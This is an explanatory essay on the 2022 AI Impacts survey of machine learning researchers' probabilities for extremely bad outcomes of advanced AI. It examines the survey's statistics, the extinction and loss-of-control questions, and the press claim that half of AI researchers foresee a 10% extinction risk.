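# How Bad a Future Machine Learning Researchers Expect: Katja Grace's Analysis of the 2022 Expert Survey

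## What the survey asked and what Grace's post reported

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley, California, sent a survey about the future of artificial intelligence to people who publish in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The New York Times, The Economist, Vox and others later cited this survey, the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. One question asked how good or bad the long-run effect of very advanced AI would be for humanity. On 8 March 2023 Katja Grace, who had run the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun, published a chart of every answer to that question in a short post, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

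Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and is its lead researcher; AI Impacts gives her background as philosophy, economics and human ecology. The project gathers evidence on when human-level AI might arrive and how it would affect the world. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. AI Impacts had asked researchers similar questions in 2016. In August 2022, Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the new survey was as close to the 2016 one as was practical, apart from a couple of additions. This similarity makes it possible to compare answers given six years apart.

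AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the procedure. The team listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and randomly assigned them to either its own survey or one that another group was running. It wrote to those whose email addresses it could find, about 4,271 people, usually offering payment and without mentioning AI risk. It received 738 responses, or 17%, some of them partial. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to around fifteen minutes, and the opening page asked for "your current best guesses". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 559 of these respondents answered the question about long-run effects.

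### The five-outcome question

The question depends on the definition of "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could do all this would count even if nobody had put it to use. This definition appeared directly above the question on the AI Impacts questionnaire.

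Respondents then had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of overall long-run impact on humanity. The best was "extremely good", for which the questionnaire gave a rapid increase in human flourishing as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. In between came "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad". AI Impacts added two separate questions about extinction in 2022 because the meaning of the worst category had come to seem unclear.

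The question assumes that HLMI will exist, so each answer is the probability of an outcome given that HLMI arrives. To get the overall probability of an HLMI catastrophe, one has to multiply by the probability that HLMI is ever built. A researcher who writes 10% in the last box and thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever being built believes there is a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. A colleague who also writes 10% but is certain that HLMI will come believes the chance is 10%, yet their answers look identical in the data. The answers also exclude harm from AI systems that fall short of HLMI.

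The question also has no deadline. HLMI could arrive at any time, and "the long run" has no end date, so an answer of 10% is not a forecast for the respondent's own lifetime. Elsewhere in the survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, assuming no major disruption to science, but individual respondents disagreed enormously about the date.

### One column per respondent

Grace's first summary, in August 2022, reported that the median answer for the worst category was 5%, with 48% of respondents putting it at 10% or more and 25% putting it at 0. Many different distributions would fit those figures. Her March 2023 post showed the actual distribution in a graph.

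In the chart each respondent is a single thin column, divided into five bands according to how that person split the 100%. Grace lined the columns up by the size of the band for "extremely bad", which is black, so that the least worried people stand at one end and the most worried at the other. A further chart holds the same columns in order of general optimism, and another gives the answers from 2016. (She warned that her software might have distorted the widths of some columns or dropped a few, so exact figures are better taken from the data than from the picture.)

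Roughly the first 140 of the chart's 559 columns contain no black, because those respondents, 25% of the total, gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0. Some of them may have meant a chance too small to bother typing, since every box on the form started at 0 and leaving the last one unchanged counted as an answer of 0. About 27% of respondents gave a probability above 0 but below 10%. The other 48% gave at least 10%, with about 39% staying below 50% and 9% answering 50% or more. That last group forms what Grace called the "big new black bar of doom" at the end of the chart.

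More than twice as many respondents gave at least half their probability to an "extremely good" future as to an "extremely bad" one. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a May 2023 article by Mathias Sundin of the optimistic news site Warp News, counts 110 people (20%) in the first group and 50 in the second. Sundin's broader criticism is of how others have used the survey, but his count comes from the same 559 answers as Grace's chart and agrees with her figure of 9% for the second group.

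### Medians, means and shares

The table gives the median and mean for each outcome in both surveys, in per cent. The 2016 medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the other figures come from AI Impacts.

| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 10 | 27 | 24 |
| On balance good | 25 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
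| More or less neutral | 20 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The mean for an outcome is the sum of everyone's answers divided by the number of people. All the columns in Grace's chart are meant to have the same height and width, so the fraction of the total area that is black equals the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, 14%. Each respondent's answers add up to 100%, so the five means must too. The 2022 means add up to 99% only because of rounding.

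The median for each outcome is the middle answer when all the answers for that outcome are ranked by size. The five medians for 2022 add up to 60. They don't have to total 100, because the researcher in the middle for "extremely good" is generally not the one in the middle for "extremely bad", so the medians don't describe any one researcher's view. Suppose three researchers are each certain of a different outcome, one good, one neutral and one bad. Each outcome then receives the answers 0, 0 and 100, so each median is 0 and the medians add up to 0. For the same reason, it is wrong to add the 10 and the 5 at the bottom of the table and report that the median researcher gives bad outcomes a 15% chance.

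Grace added the mean probabilities of the two bad outcomes and wrote that the researchers put 31% of their credence on AI making the world "markedly worse". The sum is correct, since means can be added, but "markedly" is her word, and a respondent could have used "on balance bad" for a modest net loss. The two good outcomes add up to 50%.

For all five outcomes the mean in 2022 is above the median, and the gap is widest for "extremely good" (14 points) and "extremely bad" (9 points). That happens when most people give an outcome a little and a minority give it a great deal. Nine invented answers for the worst outcome, in per cent, behave in much the same way as the real ones:

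0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 63

The median is 5, the fifth of the nine answers. The answers add up to 126, so the mean is 14. Four of the nine people, or 44%, answered 10 or more. One thinks disaster is more likely than not, and two rule it out. All of these statements correctly describe the same nine people, so a writer could choose among them to calm or frighten an audience without saying anything false.

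The median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave the worst category a probability of 5% or higher. Grace warns against misreading it as the share of researchers who expect disaster, and remarks that such a result would be much less alarming. If five of a hundred researchers were certain of catastrophe and the other ninety-five were certain it would not happen, one could hope that the five were cranks. The median in that case would be 0%, and the mean would be 5%.

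The other figures can be misread in the same way. Of the 48% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, most thought it less likely than not, so 48% is not the share who expect one. If "expecting" such an outcome means giving it even odds or better, that share is the 9% in the black bar.

These 50 people have a large effect on the mean. Each of them answered at least 50, so together they account for at least 4.5 of its 14 points, or nearly a third, though they are only an eleventh of the respondents. The median would still be 5 even if all of them had answered 100.

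But the median has a weakness too. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at one value and then jump to another. On this question, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more. If about a dozen more people, or roughly one respondent in fifty, had answered 10% instead of something lower, the median, and so the figure in a headline, would have been 10% instead of 5%.

### What changed between 2016 and 2022

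The 2016 survey went to authors from the same two conferences, who had published there in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the five-outcome question in the same words. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% then as well. AI Impacts thought it worth special notice at the time that scientists should give their own project such odds of an outcome near human extinction, while allowing that the figure might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". A second crowd of respondents producing the same median makes an accident less likely. It does not dispose of the worry, because a common habit of writing 5 for anything remote would also repeat itself. (A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, with somewhat different wording, produced a median of 2%.)

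Other measures did rise. The mean probability given to the worst outcome went from 9% to 14%, and the mean for the two bad outcomes together went from 23% to 31%. The share of respondents who put "extremely bad" at 50% or more went from 3% to 9%, the change Grace found most notable.

A steady median with a rising mean suggests that opinion shifted at the pessimistic end of the ranking. The nine invented answers reproduce the pattern almost exactly, since lowering the 63 to 18 and leaving the other eight alone reduces the mean from 14 to 9 but keeps the median at 5. The real figures allow a rough estimate of how much the pessimists contributed. The share of respondents who answered 50% or more grew by 6 percentage points. This group's average answer is at least 50% by definition, so if that average was the same in both years, the group's growth added at least 3 of the 5 points by which the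 mean rose, and everyone else accounts for the rest.

Grace and colleagues point out in their 2025 article that the median probability for "extremely good" fell by half between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 20% to 10%. The mean for that outcome fell by only 3 points, which suggests that a group of firm enthusiasts held up the average while the typical respondent became less optimistic. The medians for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" fell by 5 points each. The median for the worst outcome stayed at 5%, so the field as a whole did not move towards expecting catastrophe, although a larger minority had come to think the worst outcome as likely as not.

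The two surveys don't show whether any particular researcher changed their mind. The first sampled researchers who published in 2015 and the second those who published in 2021. The field had many newcomers, who could account for the difference as easily as changed minds could. The 3% in 2016 was also about a dozen people at most. An increase from that to 50 people out of 559 is larger than chance would ordinarily produce, but it may not have been the start of a trend. When AI Impacts asked a larger group the same question in 2023, the median was still 5% and the mean was back at 9%.

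## What "extremely bad" covers and whether it means extinction

The five-outcome question gives human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A respondent could also have been thinking of a nuclear war that AI helped to start, or a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as extremely bad, so the median of 5% and the mean of 14% don't measure how much of that probability they assigned to extinction.

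### The check added in 2022

To check whether "extremely bad" meant extinction, AI Impacts asked some of the 2022 respondents one of two new questions. The extinction question was about the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control question was about the same outcomes but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% among the 149 people who answered the extinction question and 10% among the 162 who answered the loss-of-control question.

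These numbers were close to the 5% for "extremely bad". In August 2022 Grace took this to mean that respondents to the older question were "not just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". In her March 2023 post for AI Impacts, she called it a guess that much of the "extremely bad" answer refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. The 2025 article is more cautious still, saying that the similarity "might suggest" that most of the outcomes people imagined were on that scale.

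The reasoning is sound, though limited. Extinction is extremely bad by anyone's standards, so a consistent person can't give it a higher probability than they give "extremely bad" outcomes overall. If respondents had mostly had lesser disasters in mind, they should have given extinction a much lower probability than "extremely bad" outcomes, but they didn't.

But a median describes only the middle of a group. Suppose five people give extremely bad outcomes probabilities of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50%, and, in the same order, give extinction or disempowerment 0, 1, 5, 5 and 5%. Both medians are 5%, but the first set of answers adds up to 76 percentage points and the second to 16. Nearly four fifths of the probability on "extremely bad" is therefore on outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment, and all of that comes from the two most worried people.

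The real answers were probably not that lopsided. The median of 10% on the loss-of-control question means that about half of that group gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 48% of respondents had given "extremely bad" at least 10%, so the two sets of answers roughly agree at a second point as well as at the median. But agreement at these points is not evidence about the 9% of respondents who put "extremely bad" at 50% or more, and they contribute a large part of the mean. We would need to know what those people had in mind to read the mean of 14% as a probability of extinction or disempowerment.

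Only the five-outcome question also tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Anyone who doubts HLMI will ever arrive should therefore give a lower probability on the extinction question, unless they think less capable systems could also cause such harm. Similar medians could therefore hide a real difference. Comparing each person's two answers would be a better test than comparing medians, although it would still not show what kind of disaster the person was picturing.

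### The part and the whole

The narrower of the two new questions, about losing control of AI, oddly got the higher median. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Others include a war fought with AI weapons or a terrorist group using AI to engineer a virus. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control must therefore think there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI advances of all kinds.

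Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and offers two explanations for the result. One is that, by chance, the group of 162 people may have included a larger share of worried people than the group of 149.

Grace adds that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, which makes this more plausible. Because people favour round numbers, a handful of respondents can then move the median from one to the other, making the risk appear to double.

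A rough calculation shows that chance could easily produce this gap. Suppose the wording had no effect, and 48% of researchers would answer 10% or more to either question, as they did for "extremely bad". If one drew random groups of 149 and 162, the loss-of-control group would have a median of 10% and the extinction group a lower one about one time in five. That is too often for the 2022 result to count as evidence of anything but chance.

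The other explanation is the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. "Future AI advances" brings nothing particular to mind, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" suggests a cause and the beginnings of a story, which can seem likelier than the vague statement that includes it. If this happened, it isn't obvious which number to correct. People may have overrated the danger because the specific wording made it vivid, or underrated it because the general wording brought no example to mind.

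When AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2023 with larger groups, the narrower one again had the higher median, which is slight evidence for the heuristic. But the difference was small. Of those asked the narrower question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked the broader one, and random variation could still explain that gap. The 2022 answers are best read as one result, a median somewhere between 5% and 10%, and not as evidence that researchers fear loss of control more than AI catastrophe in general.

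### Extinction or disempowerment

Both of the newer questions group extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning that people survive but permanently lose their say over what happens to them. Grace published AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer criticisms of the survey. In it, she explains that she was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity, not only in cases where everyone dies.

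The wording still leaves respondents to decide what counts as "similarly severe" disempowerment, so two researchers who expect the same future could give quite different answers. One might include a future in which machines make every important decision while people live in comfort, and another might consider that future a good one. A permanent dictatorship run by a few people with the help of AI would disempower nearly everyone, but arguably not "the human species", since the dictators belong to it.

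Grace now lists as one of the survey's main limitations that it isn't clear how much of the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents mentioned other risks in open-ended comments and, in her experience, AI researchers commonly express more concern about other things. This evidence is thin, as she more or less acknowledges by calling part of it anecdotal. Someone who mentions dictatorship in a comment may still have had extinction in mind when giving a number.

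She also concedes that it can be misleading to summarise the results as a "risk of extinction" if many respondents had some other catastrophe in mind. People may associate extinction with different causes than disempowerment, so the summary could direct attention to the wrong dangers. Grace had used the shorthand herself in August 2022, when she described the 5% as the median chance of "human extinction from AI in general". She argues that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, because extinction and disempowerment would be about equally terrible. That is true when deciding whether the danger deserves attention, but less so when deciding what to do about it, since a plan to prevent a lethal virus would do little to stop people from gradually handing over control to machines.

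A survey that asks only about literal extinction would help separate the two. Ezra Karger and others ran one in 2022, and Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%. This is not much lower than AI Impacts' 5%, but the experts were different people, and the question had a deadline. The 3% figure also has an uncertainty range of about 0.5% to 10%, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 5% is for extinction.

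### What worries researchers most

A group at University College London asked AI researchers about their worries without mentioning extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take an unpaid survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. Along with multiple-choice questions, the survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

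The team received 3,718 answers to that question and sorted them by hand into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common concern (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). About 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned hype. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

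The 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI may not follow human values or stay under human control, is a separate category with 4% of the answers. "Disempowerment" is another, with 1%. AI Impacts' loss-of-control question covers ground that belongs to all three, which together account for at most 8.4% of the answers. The true figure may be lower, because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories, and because some people who worry about control have nothing as drastic as extinction in mind. (A worry about jobs may also be less separate from extinction than it looks. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that the two are basically one issue and would probably arrive together.)

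O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the truth about the future, and gives them no other way to describe risk. They think this kind of survey hides the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. A related page from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers are valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting the future.

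This objection is partly right. A question that accepts only a number leaves no room for a researcher to say that it is a distraction, and it can't show whether that researcher would have brought up extinction unprompted. The complaint about diversity is weaker, because the answers varied widely. A quarter of AI Impacts' respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 9% thought it at least as likely as not. The headline median hides this disagreement, but anyone can see it in the full set of answers.

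Grace in turn criticizes the London survey in the AI Impacts FAQ, pointing out that it had a 4% response rate and that the team left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The London team reports a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses it analyzed are about 4% of those invited. The team says it excluded the completed surveys because it counted only people who had ticked a consent box, and it assumes that respondents were not perfectly representative.

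Both surveys could be flawless and still produce these different results. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and be certain that it is already flooding the internet with misinformation. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, even though she would still put the probability of extinction at 5%. If everyone in the field thought as she does, one survey would produce a median of 5% and the other a score of zero for existential risk.

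Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked well down the list. Respondents to the same survey gave human extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that "concern" is ambiguous, since a development may deserve it for being likely, disastrous, or both.

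The London question has the same ambiguity, and it records only what came first to mind, so it can't distinguish someone for whom extinction was a close second from someone who thinks it absurd. A probability shows how likely a person thinks something is, but not how much they care about it or whether they had thought about it at all before the survey.

The two results are still a little hard to reconcile. At least half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more, and anyone who multiplied the chance of a disaster by its harm would rank a 5% chance of human extinction above almost everything else. One would therefore expect more than 3% of AI researchers to name it as their greatest worry. AI Impacts' question set no deadline, which may explain some of the difference, since people can easily rank a danger that might be centuries away below a current one. The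 question also assumed HLMI, which may explain some more. The London team asked about AI in general, and its respondents who thought human-level AI inevitable were several times as likely to mention existential risk or alignment as those who did not. Perhaps many of the people who answered 5% were thinking of something less final than extinction, as Grace now suspects. Or perhaps they gave a number because they were asked for one, and had little confidence in it.

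## Whom the figures speak for: the claim about "half of AI researchers"

Much of the public encountered the respondents' answers about "extremely bad" outcomes as a simpler claim, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. This claim generalizes from the respondents to the whole profession. Whether the data support that depends partly on how many people responded, but much more on whether those who didn't would have given similar answers.

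### How the claim spread

On 24 March 2023, sixteen days after Grace published her chart, the claim appeared in the opinion section of The New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on it. (Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology.) They then described a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of these people gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

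Harris and Raskin also used the figure in a talk called "The AI Dilemma", and Harris shared a video of it on 13 April. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted three mentions of the survey in the video. On 25 April the physicist Max Tegmark made the claim twice in Time magazine. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) compared AI to an approaching asteroid that half of all astronomers thought at least 10% likely to wipe out humanity.

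The claim lost qualifications as it was repeated. AI Impacts had reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The Times essay still mentioned disempowerment and attributed the view to half of "those surveyed". Tegmark mentioned only extinction and attributed the view to "half of AI researchers".

The Times essay was wrong about how many people the figure covered. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered the loss-of-control question, and half of those gave a probability of 10% or more. The essay's wording, about extinction "from future A.I. systems", is closer to the broader extinction question, which 149 other people answered. Their median was 5%, so fewer than half gave 10% or more.

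The essay's description of the respondents was wrong too. They qualified by having published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, which a graduate student can do as well as a famous professor, and they didn't have to work for a leading company or any company. When AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. The plane comparison depends on the engineers having built the plane, and the people who were building the most advanced AI systems worked largely in industry. (Sundin's objection to the comparison is that nobody yet had a blueprint for the plane.)

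By 2026 the figure seems to have lost its prominence, though the evidence is slight. The producers of *The AI Doc*, a documentary released that March, chose AI as their subject after watching "The AI Dilemma". Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* singled out three misleading claims in the film, and the survey figure was not among them. In September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared his estimate with those of other prominent people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who gave 10% to 20%. Individual estimates like these don't depend on who answered a survey, but they can't show how many other researchers agree.

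### The fact-checks

Three critics examined the claim in April and May 2023. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes in Techdirt, found that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt thought it quite a stretch to present 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. She called the claim false and asked both publications for corrections. Sundin calculated a response rate of 4% by dividing the 162 people who answered the question by the 4,271 AI Impacts had contacted. He also objected that the claim's promoters had chosen the more alarming of two similar questions.

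These points make a strong case against the claim. A statement about an entire profession came from 81 people, all drawn from authors at two conferences. About 96% of those contacted did not answer the question, and a similar question produced a median half as high.

The critics are right that the published claim went beyond the survey. AI Impacts did not contact AI researchers in general, so its results can't directly show what half of them believe. But the critics' weakest argument is the one based on the 81 people and the 4%, because both numbers are small largely for a harmless reason.

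### Small groups and random assignment

AI Impacts put most of its questions, including the one about loss of control, to only a random selection of respondents. Most of the respondents who didn't answer that question never saw it. If all 4,271 people had replied, and AI Impacts had again shown the question to 22% of them, Sundin's calculation would give a response rate of 22%, even though nobody had declined to answer.

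A small group chosen at random makes a result less precise, but doesn't push it up or down. The usual margin of error for a percentage is about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people. For 81 out of 162 it is about 8 percentage points, so the share among everyone who took the survey was probably between 42% and 58%. The size of the profession has almost no effect on this margin, which is why a fair sample of a thousand people can describe a country of millions.

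AI Impacts asked everyone in the survey the five-outcome question, so it provides a further check. Of the 559 people who answered, 48% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That category doesn't necessarily mean extinction, but the result makes it unlikely that the 50% figure was a fluke of a small sample.

Random assignment can't correct for people who quit before they reach a question. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that dropouts left "barely any room for bias", and she is right about 2023, when 95% of respondents finished the survey. For 2022, however, Grace and colleagues report that only 73% finished. More than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, so no single question caused large numbers to quit. Still, about a quarter of the 738 respondents never answered the five-outcome question, and their views on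 it are unknown.

### The people who did not reply

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 never started the survey. About 17 of every 100 replied. If the 559 answers are typical of all the respondents, 8 of those 17 would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 83 people would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have.

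Without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the data allow any figure in that range. A bigger survey doesn't solve this. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, but its response rate was 15%, so the same calculation gives a range of 6% to 91%. Grace correctly says that these response rates are normal for a large survey of specialists, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

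Neither extreme is plausible. Suppose the true share in 2022 was 25% rather than 48%. Researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would then have replied about 33% of the time, and everyone else about 12% of the time. Something about the survey would have had to make the worried researchers nearly three times as likely to take part.

Some of the evidence on this comes from 2022, but most comes from 2023, when AI Impacts ran the survey on a larger scale and somewhat differently.

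| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| People contacted | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Payment offered | usually, with $50 in the final round | $50 |
| Respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

To reduce bias in who responded to the 2022 survey, AI Impacts offered payment and kept the invitation vague. Payment gives people a reason to answer even if the subject bores them, and an invitation that doesn't mention AI risk makes it harder for them to decide whether to respond based on their opinions about it. Neither precaution fully prevents bias. Some recipients would have recognized the organization or remembered its 2016 survey, and the invitation linked to a page about that survey.

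Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and sent some invitations with no logo. If MIRI's name had attracted many people who share its fears, the invitations that carried it should have had more replies. Grace found no systematic difference, with response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders for all the logos she tried. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent tiny batches one after another and changed other parts of the invitation as she went. The mix of respondents could also have differed despite equal response rates, if a logo attracted some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

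AI Impacts ran the most useful check in 2023, when it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" gave human extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a fifteen-minute survey because of it. Grace concludes, convincingly, that an influx of people devoted to AI safety can't explain the 5% median.

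But it is a defence of the 5% median, not of the claim about half of researchers. If a group's median is 5%, fewer than half its members answered 10% or more. The people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median, 9%, so overrepresenting them would raise the share of answers above 10% even if the median stayed the same.

Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought, which limits how far they could have raised the overall share. Even if all of them had given "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower that share only from 38% to about 31%.

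Sceptics who deliberately avoid the survey could also bias the results. Grace knows of a few, and in 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey explain why. Only twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests that such motives might account for about a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many. If a tenth of non-respondents in 2022 had such motives and would all have answered below 10%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share would fall from 48% to 44%.

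This evidence doesn't prove that the 2022 sample was representative, and the best of it is about a different year. But it does make a threefold difference in willingness to reply hard to believe. A moderate bias is still quite possible, and because the starting figure is 48%, even a small one would make "half" too high.

### Framing, funding and missing conferences

Some researchers refused to take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (January 2024) that AI Impacts had written many of the questions from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey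 should ask. She adds in the FAQ that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the results would be too pessimistic. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. Some were surely just busy, but even if all of them would have put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 10%, including them would lower the share who put it at 10% or more from 38% to about 32%. There is no such count for 2022.

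Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored the 2023 invitation, because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people who get less email. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely as average to take part, but this had little effect on the results. In that highly cited group, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was somewhat lower, 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

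Mitchell's other objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, but still left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Grace doesn't reply to this in the article. Respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, but all six venues are mainly technical, so the similarity is little evidence of what researchers who specialize in ethics think. The results apply to people who publish at these venues, and another survey would be needed to cover AI researchers if ethicists are counted among them.

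Several critics distrust the survey because of who paid for it. Weiss-Blatt points out in Techdirt that MIRI fiscally sponsored AI Impacts, and that Open Philanthropy and other funders interested in existential risk supported it. Many of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey, but FTX went bankrupt before the money arrived. Weiss-Blatt also thinks the AI Impacts staff are biased, and quotes Grace's view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity (!!)".

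Grace told Scientific American that the charge of being effective altruists is "probably hard to head off", but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ she adds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and she argues that it would be odd to pay people to reduce bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the funder.

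Her answer doesn't fully address the worry, because people who share their funders' concerns don't need an incentive to ask the questions those funders care about. Shared concerns could well have influenced the choice of subject and wording. It is harder to see how they could have changed the answers once people had given them, and AI Impacts published the anonymized data, which Weiss-Blatt used for her own analysis. Weiss-Blatt also thought it was no coincidence that the 2022 survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the nearly identical 2016 survey, and it published the 2022 results in October 2025.

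### What the data allow one to say

Grace and colleagues also generalize from respondents to the wider field when they write that "the majority of AI researchers thought there was a nontrivial risk". Their claim is better supported than Tegmark's because it refers to a risk of about 5%, and that result held across several questions and among people with little interest in the subject. A claim based on a 10% threshold is less secure. In 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 38% on the five-outcome question, 41% on the version of the extinction or disempowerment question with a 100-year limit, and 51% on the loss-of-control question. The wider choice of venues doesn't explain the drop from 48% to 38% on the five-outcome question, since respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much like the rest.

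A newspaper could have reported the 2022 result accurately like this: "In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 48% of the 559 people who answered the question gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly for humanity, such as by causing human extinction. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, so the share among all of them may be different."

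## What the probabilities are worth as forecasts

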